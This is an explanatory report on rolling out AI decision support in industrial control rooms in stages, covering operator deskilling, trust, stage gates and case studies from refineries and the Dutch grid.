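# Introducing AI into industrial work in stages, with operator training: the evidence on adoption, deskilling and trust

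## What AI decision support changes in an industrial operator's job

Industrial companies are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the control rooms, production lines and maintenance shops of factories, refineries, power grids and waterworks. Some of these systems act on the equipment directly. Others, called AI decision support, offer a prediction, a warning or a recommended action and leave the decision to the operator, meaning anyone who runs, monitors or inspects industrial equipment or its output. Companies often introduce such a system in planned stages, starting with a few machines or with advice only, then extending it to more sites or users or giving it more authority, and they train operators as they go. Part of the case for staged introduction is a worry much older than present-day AI, that people who hand a task to a machine may lose the ability to do it while remaining responsible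 for it when the machine fails.

### Layers of control, and where AI enters them

A refinery furnace has a sensor that measures its temperature, a controller that compares the reading with a target (the set point), and a valve that admits more or less fuel. The reading after each adjustment is used to make the next one, so engineers call this a closed loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute (2023), contrasts this with open loop, in which established settings control the output, and manual mode, in which people control everything. Operational technology is programmable equipment that senses or changes the physical world. People use "AI in closed loop" more narrowly to mean that the AI itself changes the process without anyone approving each action.

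A large plant has many such loops. Operators monitor them from the supervisory layer, the control-room screens that show readings, trends and alarms. Site-wide systems, such as the historian (a database of past readings), are above that layer, and the company's business network is above them. Engineers call this stack the Purdue model. Separate protection systems automatically shut equipment down, or "trip" it, when a critical reading passes a safety limit, and interlocks block control actions that could start a hazard. In *Control systems*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, expects companies to keep this protection sufficiently independent of the ordinary controls.

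An alarm marks a departure from normal operation, which the operator can correct before the protection system trips. According to HSE, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may be able to claim a failure rate of one in a hundred, but no lower. These figures are planning assumptions, not measurements of any particular control room, but designers evidently placed limited reliance on operators before AI was introduced.

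The main industrial uses of AI give operators very different amounts of time to check the output. In visual inspection, a model trained on camera images marks parts as sound or defective while the line keeps moving, so an inspector may have seconds. Alarm prediction, which forecasts that a reading is about to leave its normal range, allows minutes. Set-point advice proposes new targets for the controllers, such as a furnace temperature that would save fuel, and can often wait while the operator considers it. Predictive maintenance estimates when a machine will fail. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, and several partners includes a fictional planning example in which the goal is to detect generator failures 30 days in advance.

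CISA and ASD's ACSC find predictive models mostly in the lower layers, from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) mostly in the business network. AI agents, a more recent addition, are software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions autonomously. The agencies list them under business workflows. They advise caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before the operator notices it.

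### One upset, handled twice

Suppose an operator is looking after a refinery unit whose main compressor runs on steam, and a power fluctuation elsewhere on the site disturbs the boilers. Steam pressure starts to fall. If it falls far enough, the compressor trips, the unit shuts down and the refinery has to burn off gas at the flare.

An operator who has only alarms and trend displays may spot the drop in steam pressure on a trend line while scanning the screens. Otherwise the operator learns of it from the low-pressure alarm, which may come with a dozen others, since one disturbance can set off alarms in every system it reaches. The operator then has to work out the cause. A faulty pressure sensor, a failing boiler and a neighboring unit drawing too much steam can all produce the same alarm, so the operator has to check other readings to tell them apart. If the compressor is also slowing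 down, for example, the pressure drop is probably real. The operator then decides which equipment can go without steam for a while, cuts it off and watches whether the pressure recovers. If the alarm came late, there may be no time for most of these steps.

With an AI trained on records of earlier dips, a message appears on the operator's screen well before the low-pressure alarm would have sounded. It contains a forecast of the dip, a probable cause and a short list of equipment to cut off. This lead time is realistic. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a Honeywell system flagged five pressure dips an average of 12 minutes ahead, according to Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025).

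Dividing an operator's job into functions helps show which parts the AI has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four functions that a designer can automate, each to a different degree: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. For the operator, these are noticing, diagnosing, choosing and acting.

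| Function | Alarms and trends only | AI decision support | AI in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Operator scans; alarms catch what has crossed a limit | AI forecasts the dip | AI |
| Diagnosing | Operator compares readings | AI offers a cause; operator may check it | AI |
| Choosing | Operator decides what to cut off | AI proposes; operator accepts, changes or rejects | AI |
| Acting | Operator cuts off the steam users | Operator cuts off the steam users | AI, with the operator monitoring |

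An operator with decision support still makes the decision and acts on it, but no longer does most of the thinking that used to lead up to it, and now also has to judge whether to believe the system's message. Twelve minutes is probably plenty of time to cut off a few steam users, but it may not be enough to establish whether a forecast is correct when the pressure gauge still looks normal. The outcome doesn't always help the operator learn, either. If the pressure holds after the cut, the cut may have worked, or the forecast may have been wrong.

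Operators who use AI decision support risk losing situation awareness, which means knowing what the process is doing, why, and what it will do next. They build this awareness largely by scanning and diagnosing. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, traces its loss under automation to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency (checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants) and weaker mental engagement with the task. She also cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. Operators who have lost situation awareness may well not realize it, and so have no reason to check the process more closely.

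### The ironies of automation

The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates machine learning in the control room and deals with conventional automatic control, mainly in process plants. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can specify. This leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that consists mostly of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

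Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and quickly, with as few actions as possible, whereas an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling, which is difficult for a novice.

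Operators also need a working understanding of the plant, which they acquire only by trying things and seeing the results. They recall best what they use often, and classroom theory does not stick without practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Researchers now distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had, from never-skilling, the failure to acquire it in the first place.

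Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has to act on minimal information. A 12-minute warning is plenty for an operator who has been following the process, but perhaps too little for one who has been waiting for messages.

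Bainbridge thought that asking the operator to monitor the automation was the more serious irony. Laboratory research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice when the alarm system is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions in real time, and can only decide whether they look acceptable, using the same human judgment that the designer had found inadequate.

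Her conclusion was that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge thought this argument about machines that act also applied to machines that only advise. She argued that operators who follow advice react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than operators who generate the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also cited a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

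Bainbridge's argument is well reasoned, but her paper offers little direct evidence that operators lose skill under automation. She compared the smooth control of experienced operators with the oscillating control of inexperienced ones, and did not follow the same people through years of automation. She inferred the decline from the general fact that unused skills fade. She also reported that pilots using an autopilot planned more deeply during aircraft emergencies, presumably because it freed them to think, and she accepted that a plant with frequent alarms gives its operators plenty of practice in normal work. The argument therefore predicts that skill loss will be worst where trouble is rare, but not how large the loss will be or how soon it will come.

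Endsley extended the argument to AI. She argues that a model that has learned from data has no rules an operator could read, so people have to guess its limits from experience, and they often guess wrong. The model may also change as it learns, which can make an operator's understanding of it out of date. Her remark that AI is "still not that intelligent" was based on the ChatGPT of early 2023 and no longer holds up, but her main argument does not depend on it. She argues that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and to be able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. If she is right, better AI makes the problem worse. She made the same point to the offshore industry in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, saying that people watching an AI find it hardest to concentrate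 when it is working well.

Emergency planning in industry depends on operators still being able to run a unit by hand. NIST recommends that a system in trouble be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, and finally to fully manual operation. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and they warn in the same guidance that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills.

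### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Loss of skill is one way the partnership between operator and AI can go wrong. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation, in terms researchers still use. *Use* means voluntarily switching the automation on or off. *Misuse* means relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. An operator who cuts off steam users whenever the AI sends a message, without checking the boilers, is misusing it. *Disuse* means neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped. *Abuse* means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

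False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose the steam model makes one forecast an hour, catches 95 percent of dips, and gives a false warning in 1 percent of the hours when no dip is coming. If a dip comes once in 1,000 hours, the operator will see about ten false warnings for every true one and may reasonably stop paying attention. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on designers who ignore how often the event occurs, known as its base rate, when they decide how sensitive to make an alarm. Control Global reported the five correct warnings at Port Arthur but not the number of false ones, so its report doesn't show whether the system has this problem.

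The terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse can make an operator's behavior look more like a personal failing than it is. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was there to stop them. Under Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 definitions, that is disuse. But it was also probably the only practice the operators would get at running the plant by hand, whether or not they intended it as practice. Bainbridge took the case as a sign of how much skill matters to people, both for their standing among colleagues and for their confidence that they can take over. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If so, much of what operators later do with an AI results from decisions managers made when they introduced it.

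### Order, pace and training

A staged rollout requires decisions about what the AI may do at first, when it may do more, and what operators practice in the meantime. If operators still do the whole job at first, they can compare the AI's forecasts with their own and learn where it goes wrong before anything depends on it. The right pace is harder to assess, because each successful step removes some of the work that kept operators competent. A slow rollout might protect their skill, or it might only spread the same loss over more years.

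Much then depends on whether training restores what each step removes. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that seemed laughable, giving them practice on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she noted, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses to particular faults. Companies introducing AI today face the same problem with a tool that takes over more of the noticing and diagnosing than the controllers she had in mind. It is unclear whether the order and pace of its introduction, together with training, can prevent the loss she described or only delay it.

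## What is introduced in stages, and what decides the next step

Introducing AI in stages means widening at least one of four things in planned steps: the AI's authority, the sites where it runs, the people who use it, or the tasks and operating conditions it covers. These changes affect operators differently. Adding a second site changes nothing for operators at the first, but an AI given more authority takes over work that everyone using it has been doing.

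### Authority, sites, users and tasks

The AI's authority has roughly four levels. In shadow mode, the AI runs on live data, and the company records its output without showing it to operators or acting on it. At the advice level, operators see the output and make any changes themselves. At the approval level, the AI prepares a change and makes it once an operator accepts. In a bounded closed loop, the AI changes the process without approval for each change, within limits engineers have set, such as moving a temperature target by no more than one degree an hour.

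Going from advice to approval may be quite a large step in practice, even though a person still decides every time. An operator who enters a new target by hand must at least find the right controller and see its current value, whereas approving takes one click.

During shadow mode, the AI can be wrong without harming the process. Engineers compare each forecast with what happened later and count the misses and false warnings. Operators work as before, so this is the last good opportunity to record how well they do without the AI. Trials with staggered starts also need this baseline.

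Shadow mode has some limits as a test. If an operator prevents a dip that the AI forecast, the log records a false warning even though the forecast was right. Set-point advice is harder to check, because the process never ran at the AI's proposed target. Operators also don't see the messages, so the company learns nothing about how they will respond.

A model trained on records from a unit at one site may do worse at the next site, where the equipment has aged differently. The operators there have also never seen the system make a mistake. A cautious company would therefore start again in shadow mode at each new site, however good the results were at the first.

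Choosing the first users involves a trade-off. Experienced operators are the most likely to notice bad advice, but new operators need advice more and are also the ones at risk of never-skilling. A company might use the AI first for steady running and add start-ups later, because start-ups are rarer and leave fewer records to train a model on.

One system can operate at different levels in different conditions, for example running in closed loop during steady operation but only giving advice during start-ups. But a company that extends the AI to a new unit and raises its authority in the same month will struggle to tell which change caused any problems that follow.

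### Pilots and switchovers

A pilot tests whether a system works, but a company can run one without deciding what will follow. The pilot counts as a stage only if someone wrote down beforehand what the next step would be and what result would prevent it. Otherwise it may drift into normal use, because the software is already installed and nobody has a reason to remove it.

In a one-day switchover, the company turns on the whole system for everyone at once and trains operators afterward. Operators learn about the system's errors while those errors are already affecting production. No crew is still working the old way, so the company has no comparison group. Sometimes a company has little choice, for instance when it replaces a control room's entire software and can't sensibly run two sets of screens. Decision support rarely requires a one-day switchover, since the company can add it to the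 existing screens one crew at a time.

### Stage gates

A stage gate is the set of conditions a company must meet before the next step begins. It specifies what to measure, who decides, what sends the system back a stage, and when operators train.

A gate has to count missed events separately from how often operators agree with the AI overall. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Forge Cognition, an AI platform for running buildings that lets operators open each alarm the AI has classified and mark whether they agree. A gate could use this record. But Honeywell's chief technology officer said that 90 to 95 percent of security and access-control alarms were false at Nvidia's headquarters, where the companies tested the system. A program that dismissed every alarm there would be right at least nine times in ten and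 would still miss every real intrusion.

Rare events cause another difficulty. The Honeywell system at Port Arthur flagged five steam-pressure dips. Even if those were the only dips, five catches out of five would be weak evidence of reliability. A system that catches each dip with probability *p* has a *p*⁵ chance of catching all five, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.55. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, then, a perfect score can't rule out a system that misses almost half of all dips. Ruling out a catch rate below 90 percent would take 29 successes in a row, or more than three years of running at one dip per 1,000 hours. That is too long to wait, so for rare events the gate also has to rely on old records and simulated faults.

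The test for moving to the next stage should cover the operators as well as the AI. It should check whether they reject advice that the testers know to be wrong, and whether they can still run the unit with the AI off. These checks are more informative than how often operators accept the AI's advice, because a 98 percent acceptance rate may mean that the advice is excellent or that operators accept it without reading it.

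Someone responsible for the plant's safety and output should decide when to move to the next stage. The vendor may understand the system best, but it also sells the next stage. Lichtenberg reports that Honeywell's building platform has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, though for now the company is holding back the autonomous one. Its technology chief expects people to stay in the loop for "probably next two to three years", after which customers will decide. That gives a timeframe, but the decision should depend on whether the system has met a set condition.

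Moving back a stage should be easier than moving forward. A move forward can wait for a monthly meeting, but a shift supervisor at three in the morning needs to be able to limit the system to giving advice, or turn it off, and explain the decision later.

Operators should be trained before the gate. Those who will start receiving advice in June should learn in May how the AI fails, while it is still in shadow mode and engineers can teach from a fresh log of its mistakes. The gate can then include a test of what the operators learned. The company also has to repeat the test at later gates, since a skill can fade after an operator has passed.

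### The December 2025 guidance

The closest thing to official advice on these steps is the guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC on AI in operational technology. The US National Security Agency, one of the partners, announced it on December 3, 2025 (NSA, 2025). It advises owners of critical infrastructure but is not a regulation.

The agencies want testing to begin away from the live process, on dedicated test equipment. Simple setups allow quick changes early on. Later tests should use more realistic systems, including real control hardware, that are still outside production. A company should move the AI into production only after sufficient testing on these systems, and the agencies say even that move is for "additional testing".

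Once the AI is on the live plant, they advise companies to limit its active control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because it may respond too slowly. For more passive systems, they suggest passing recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Where an AI is actively updating the control logic, they say safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state should trigger human involvement. They are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

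They also tell companies to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. Owners should know how the number of false positives compares with the base rate of real events, and should get their vendors to specify when an operator can disable an AI feature. Each company chooses its own thresholds.

The agencies warn that staff may misread the AI's outputs as well as lose manual skills. They suggest teaching operators to check the AI against an independent source, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is invalid. This is sensible, but the agencies' thresholds for going back concern the AI's performance, not the operators' skill. In their generator-maintenance example, the success targets are 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance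 costs and 10 percent better equipment effectiveness, which a company could meet even if its maintenance staff forgot how to diagnose a generator.

The agencies also say that human oversight of AI keeps people trained for emergencies. But Bainbridge points out that following advice gives operators little practice in thinking, which is a reason to doubt the agencies' claim.

### An invented example: advice for a distillation column

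A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam heats the bottom, the lighter component rises as vapor, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Some of this liquid leaves as product, and the rest flows back down the column, which makes the product purer. More steam and more returned liquid give a purer product but use more energy.

Suppose the product may contain at most 1 percent impurity. Operators keep it at about 0.6 percent, because a bad batch is expensive and the steam is charged to someone else's budget. The column uses 20 tonnes of steam an hour. The company buys an AI that proposes a new temperature target every hour. It should allow the column to run at 0.8 percent impurity with 4 percent less steam, saving 0.8 tonnes an hour.

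The company has 20 operators in five crews. Before anyone sees the AI adviser, each operator does a simulator exercise, bringing the column back to normal after a sudden change in the feed. They take 40 minutes on average. At each later gate, they repeat the exercise without the AI. As a group, they also see 100 wrong recommendations and 100 right ones on the simulator. The right ones are included because an operator could otherwise get full marks by rejecting everything.

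| Stage | What the AI must show | What operators must show | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, three months | Predicted impurity within 0.1 percentage points of the laboratory result in 95% of samples; no advice when engineers replay recorded sensor faults | All have done the baseline exercise and the training on the adviser's errors | A failed test means retraining the model and repeating the stage |
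| Advice, six months | Product within specification as often as before, with less steam | At least 90 wrong recommendations rejected and 90 right ones accepted; average recovery within 44 minutes without the AI | Two bad laboratory samples in a week: back to shadow mode |
| Action after approval, six months | The same, and no proposed change outside the engineers' limits | The same tests | Two bad samples, or a proposal outside the limits: back to advice |
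| Bounded closed loop, reviewed every six months | The same, with each move at most 0.5 °C an hour and within 2 °C of the engineers' target | The same tests | A sensor fault or a supervisor's decision: back to advice at once |

In shadow mode, engineers can check the predicted impurity only at the temperatures operators chose, so they don't know what impurity the AI's proposed temperatures would have produced. The AI therefore starts by recommending small temperature changes, and two crews receive this advice two months before the other three.

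The adviser works only while the feed is steady, so operators still do start-ups by hand. If the company begins buying a different feed, the adviser returns to shadow mode for that feed, because the model has no data on it. The adviser also starts in shadow mode on a second column nearby.

Now suppose the AI passes every test at the end of the approval stage, but the operators fail the gate because they take 52 minutes to recover the column without it. Suppose also that the AI saved 0.6 tonnes of steam an hour at the advice stage, because operators ignored some of its proposals, and 0.7 at the approval stage. In closed loop it would save the full 0.8. Moving to closed loop would then save another 0.1 tonnes an hour, or 72 tonnes a month, but would probably remove more of the practice that operators are already short of.

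The company could give the operators more practice by hand, go back to having the AI only give advice, or decide that 52 minutes is acceptable because the column shuts down safely enough on its own, which can be reasonable. But without the operators' test, the managers would have known only that the AI had passed all its tests, and would have had no reason to hesitate.

All these numbers are made up, and a 10 percent margin on recovery time has no more scientific basis than a 15 percent margin. It matters more that the company picks the margin before it knows the results.

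### Borouge at Ruwais: quickly to closed loop

Few industrial companies have published in detail the steps they followed to introduce AI. The most ambitious recent example is a project by Honeywell and the petrochemical producer Borouge at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. In June 2025, *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (Honeywell IAC, 2025) announced a proof of concept for what was to become the industry's first AI-driven control room designed for full-scale, real-time operation.

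Trials followed during 2025. In January 2026 Borouge announced, in *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), that it had completed the proof of concept in a live production environment. According to the clearest description of the test, in Ford's *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (2026), an article supplied by Honeywell, the AI identified and corrected abnormal situations by itself "with minimal operator oversight". Borouge went from announcing the project to completing a live test of closed-loop AI in a little over six months.

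Borouge says its test results "indicate the potential" for up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs. These are the companies' own figures, and Borouge has not said how long the test ran, how much of the plant it covered or what it compared the results with. *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026), a November report from the UAE's news agency, WAM, repeated the potential figures and gave no operating results.

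On June 9, 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, the product demonstrated at Ruwais, with sales to begin in the third quarter. An executive said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but the same press release says Borouge would further demonstrate the potential of autonomous operations and assess opportunities to scale them up. Honeywell was therefore offering the system to other plants while its first customer was still deciding how widely to use it.

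These announcements contain no measurements of operators' skill or trust, and no account of how anyone at Ruwais trained to take over from the AI. Borouge's chief operating officer said the project was "upskilling our people" but offered no data. Honeywell says that handing cognitive tasks to AI agents helps less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. It also expects operators' responsibilities to grow. Both may be true while the agents work, but if the agents fail, those operators will have had little chance to acquire a veteran's knowledge themselves.

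Khaleej Times' *Adnoc expands AI across energy operations, with 70 robotic use cases* (2026) reports that more than 40,000 employees of ADNOC, the energy group that held a majority stake in Borouge in 2025, had received AI training over two years. This count doesn't show whether operators can run a unit by hand.

Borouge also hopes to prove AI systems at one site and then scale them rapidly across its plants, which WAM's report describes as a way to reduce deployment risk. Testing at one site might reduce the risk of buying software that doesn't work at all, but a model could still behave differently at another plant, where the operators are new to it.

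### Port Arthur: more tasks, the same authority

TotalEnergies has given Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant more tasks at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas, but the system still only gives advice. The pilot covers the delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy residual oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) gives the dates, from a talk by Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the site. The partners launched the pilot in October 2024. Prediction of steam disturbances started in May 2025 and closed a year later. Predictions for the cycle in which the coke drums fill and empty, and for spalling, the removal of coke from the heater tubes, started in July 2025. Guidance on responding to alarms followed in January 2026.

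The drum model reached 75 percent accuracy, but TotalEnergies did not keep it because drum switching also depends on conditions the model didn't cover. The spalling model reached about the same accuracy, and Klein said it had strong potential. The verdicts probably differed because a forecast of maintenance that is needed every 28 to 30 days is useful even when it is somewhat off. TotalEnergies has not published the thresholds it used, if it set any.

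TotalEnergies' own experts had to check and approve the system's alarm guidance for more than 300 measuring and control points before operators could see it. The guidance is now available to the coker's operators in an extended evaluation.

The reported warning times for steam dips vary. Control Global gave an average of 12 minutes in November 2025, against a target of 10 to 15, and the refinery then wanted 15 to 25. Klein later spoke of 10 to 18 minutes. Honeywell's figures are lower. Ford writes of up to 10 minutes at Port Arthur, and Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant* gives 5 to 10 minutes for pilots that also included Chevron's. Honeywell's figures are for alarms in general, which may explain the difference. The higher figures come from TotalEnergies engineers, who have less reason than Honeywell to praise the product, though they were speaking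 at Honeywell's user conferences.

Klein said operators had acted on at least two of the AI's alerts. This shows that they sometimes use it, but two cases are far too few to show whether they rely on it when they should. He also said operators regard it as a valuable tool, and both he and a colleague stressed involving them from the beginning. Neither reported measuring trust or how well operators handle a dip without the AI.

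Such measurements would be especially useful here because the system is aimed at less experienced staff. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) describes it as a response to a shortage of skilled labor, meant to give early-career engineers the insight of veterans. Klein likewise found the alarm guidance most valuable for new operators, since experienced ones can often anticipate an alarm from the state of the process. The guidance might teach new operators to anticipate alarms themselves, or it might remove their need to learn.

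Ford places Port Arthur and Ruwais at opposite ends of a single progression, in which each step provides evidence for the next. This is a reasonable description of Honeywell's products, but the two plants have different operators. A Texas crew's experience with steam warnings can't prepare a crew in Abu Dhabi to supervise closed-loop AI.

### TenneT: a narrow start with planned extensions

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has published more about its reasons for going slowly. Its GridOptions tool helps operators deal with congestion, which occurs when the power flowing through a line exceeds what it can safely carry. Operators can often relieve a line at little cost by opening a switch inside a substation, which sends the power along other routes. There are an enormous number of possible switch combinations, and operators tend to consider the ones they know.

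In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the tool's first version, which TenneT deliberately kept small. It covered nine substations in one part of the grid and one kind of action. Operators used it in the evening to plan the next day, so an hour's wait for an answer was acceptable. The tool compares plans by how heavily they load the lines, both in normal operation and after the loss of any single element, and by how much switching they require. Operators choose one of the plans or none. The first version did not learn from data, although TenneT calls the tool AI. It calculated power flows for the possible configurations, searched for good sequences of them, and checked the selected plans with the simulator operators already used.

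The developers estimated from an early version that relatively simple plans could often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. They left a fuller analysis of many congested days to a later article.

The tool could have offered 20 to 30 new plans a day. TenneT decided against this, partly because the calculations took too long and partly because operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. Operators instead received a fixed shortlist, which the developers expected to update about once a month after evaluating new plans with them. The developers list possible extensions, including a larger area, other kinds of action and use closer to real time. In other words, they planned to extend the tool to more sites and tasks before giving it more authority.

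The technology has since improved. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) used TenneT data to compute every best trade-off, within set limits on switching, for a highly congested day in under three minutes. They found plans with little switching and no calculated overloads that another search method had missed. The three minutes exclude the preliminary power-flow calculations, which caused much of the delay in the first version. Even if those became instant, operators would still need time to understand a new plan. They would also have to choose the plan themselves, and the method's simplified calculation doesn't establish that a plan keeps voltages stable.

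TenneT's caution is not unusual in its industry. NESO, Britain's grid operator, found trials of such tools promising but said that current ones were still confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

Viebahn and colleagues call operators' trust crucial and say that developers involved operators throughout, but they report no measurement of trust. Koster (2025) states in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a design thesis done at TenneT, that the company's control-room program aims not to deskill operators. In October 2025 the tool still gave one-way assistance, and Koster was studying how it might move toward joint decisions.

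*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include one of GridOptions' developers, distinguishes three modes: full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI-based control in which people direct the AI's functions and can step in after a fault. GridOptions offers only the first. The paper argues that AI support has to arrive incrementally so that operators can learn and develop trust, and that TenneT should explore the more advanced modes only once the tool has sufficiently demonstrated its reliability, robustness and explainability. These conditions all concern the tool, although the reason for going slowly is the operators' learning and trust, which the paper says the current version of GridOptions does not directly address.

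## Measuring how a rollout changes operators over time

A stage gate that tests operators as well as the AI needs a measure of how the operators have changed, which a plant's ordinary output figures don't provide. In an invented example, factory inspectors look for defects in metal castings. In the month before the AI arrives, they find 76 of every 100 defects. Twelve weeks later, with the AI marking suspicious areas on their screens, they find 90. The managers conclude that the AI helps catch 14 more defects per 100 and plan the next stage.

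### What a before-and-after comparison misses

Some of the increase from 76 to 90 defects found may have nothing to do with the AI. The factory may have installed better lamps during the 12 weeks, or the inspectors may have had more practice with a new type of casting. The inspectors and the AI also found the 90 defects together. Inspectors who have learned where the AI is weak, and look hardest there, could get that result. So could inspectors who accept whatever the AI marks, or who could no longer find 76 defects if it broke down.

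Output can improve while operators' unaided skill falls sharply. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulated an organization that decides how much checking practice to pay for. Replacing a weak automated checker with a strong one raised the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker worked, but the organization stopped paying for practice because it was no longer worth the cost. When the strong checker failed, staff at first caught 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for staff who had worked with the weak one. Until that failure, managers would have seen only improvement. These figures depend on the parameters the economists chose and don't forecast any plant's losses.

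A company can also test its inspectors without the AI before and after the rollout, which is more informative but still ambiguous. A well-known study of doctors performing colonoscopies did this, and Gan and Gan point out that it can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or the mix of cases, or from longer-term trends. People also change without AI, through practice, fatigue and forgetting, so Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, argue for comparing people who used the AI with similar people who spent the same period working some other way.

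### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) turn this idea into four definitions in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They had mainly medicine in mind, but the definitions suit any job in which someone repeatedly makes the same kind of decision.

Write *Y*(past, now) for a group's average performance in a given week. "Past" is 1 if the group had the AI in every earlier week and 0 if it never did. "Now" is 1 if the group has the AI this week and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that in week 12 the factory has inspectors with all four histories:

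- Never assisted, *Y*(0,0): 80 defects found per 100.
- Assisted for the first time, *Y*(0,1): 86.
- Assisted since week 1, *Y*(1,1): 90.
- Assisted until week 11, now without the AI, *Y*(1,0): 74.

| Effect | What it measures | Formula | Castings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Benefit of having had the AI all along, compared with never | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) | 90 − 80 = +10 |
| Immediate | Benefit to a first-time user | *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0) | 86 − 80 = +6 |
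| Habituation | Difference that long use makes to work with the AI | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1) | 90 − 86 = +4 |
| Skilling | Difference that past use makes to work without the AI | *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0) | 74 − 80 = −6 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (10 = 6 + 4), because the first-time users' score cancels when you add them. The skilling effect isn't part of this sum, so if inspectors get steadily better with the AI but worse without it, the factory's output will show only the improvement.

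Long-time users find 90 defects per 100 with the AI. Inspectors who never had it also improved, from 76 to 80, so the AI adds 10. When long-time users lose the AI, they find 74. Of the 16 defects lost, 10 are the help the AI was giving and 6 reflect a change in the inspectors. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues likewise point out that people who do worse without a useful tool haven't necessarily been harmed by using it.

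A negative skilling effect can include missed learning as well as lost skill, though Wang and Baiocchi read it as a sign of deskilling. The long-time users found 76 defects before the rollout and now find 74 without the AI. If the never-assisted inspectors improved through practice, the long-time users have lost 2 points of skill and missed 4 points that they would otherwise have learned. The missed learning is closer to never-skilling. If better lamps explain the improvement, the long-time users have lost all 6 points. To tell these cases apart, the factory needs the baseline and the comparison group, and it also has to know whether the lamps changed.

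The immediate and habituation effects are most useful to a trainer when they have opposite signs. If first-time users perform worse with the AI but long-time users perform better, operators are doing worse work in the plant while they learn to use it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting them learn in realistic training sessions, or making the interface easier to learn. If the AI helps at first but the benefit then shrinks, operators may be relying on it too much or may have begun to ignore it. Those problems need opposite remedies, and a trainer can't tell them apart from the effects alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews.

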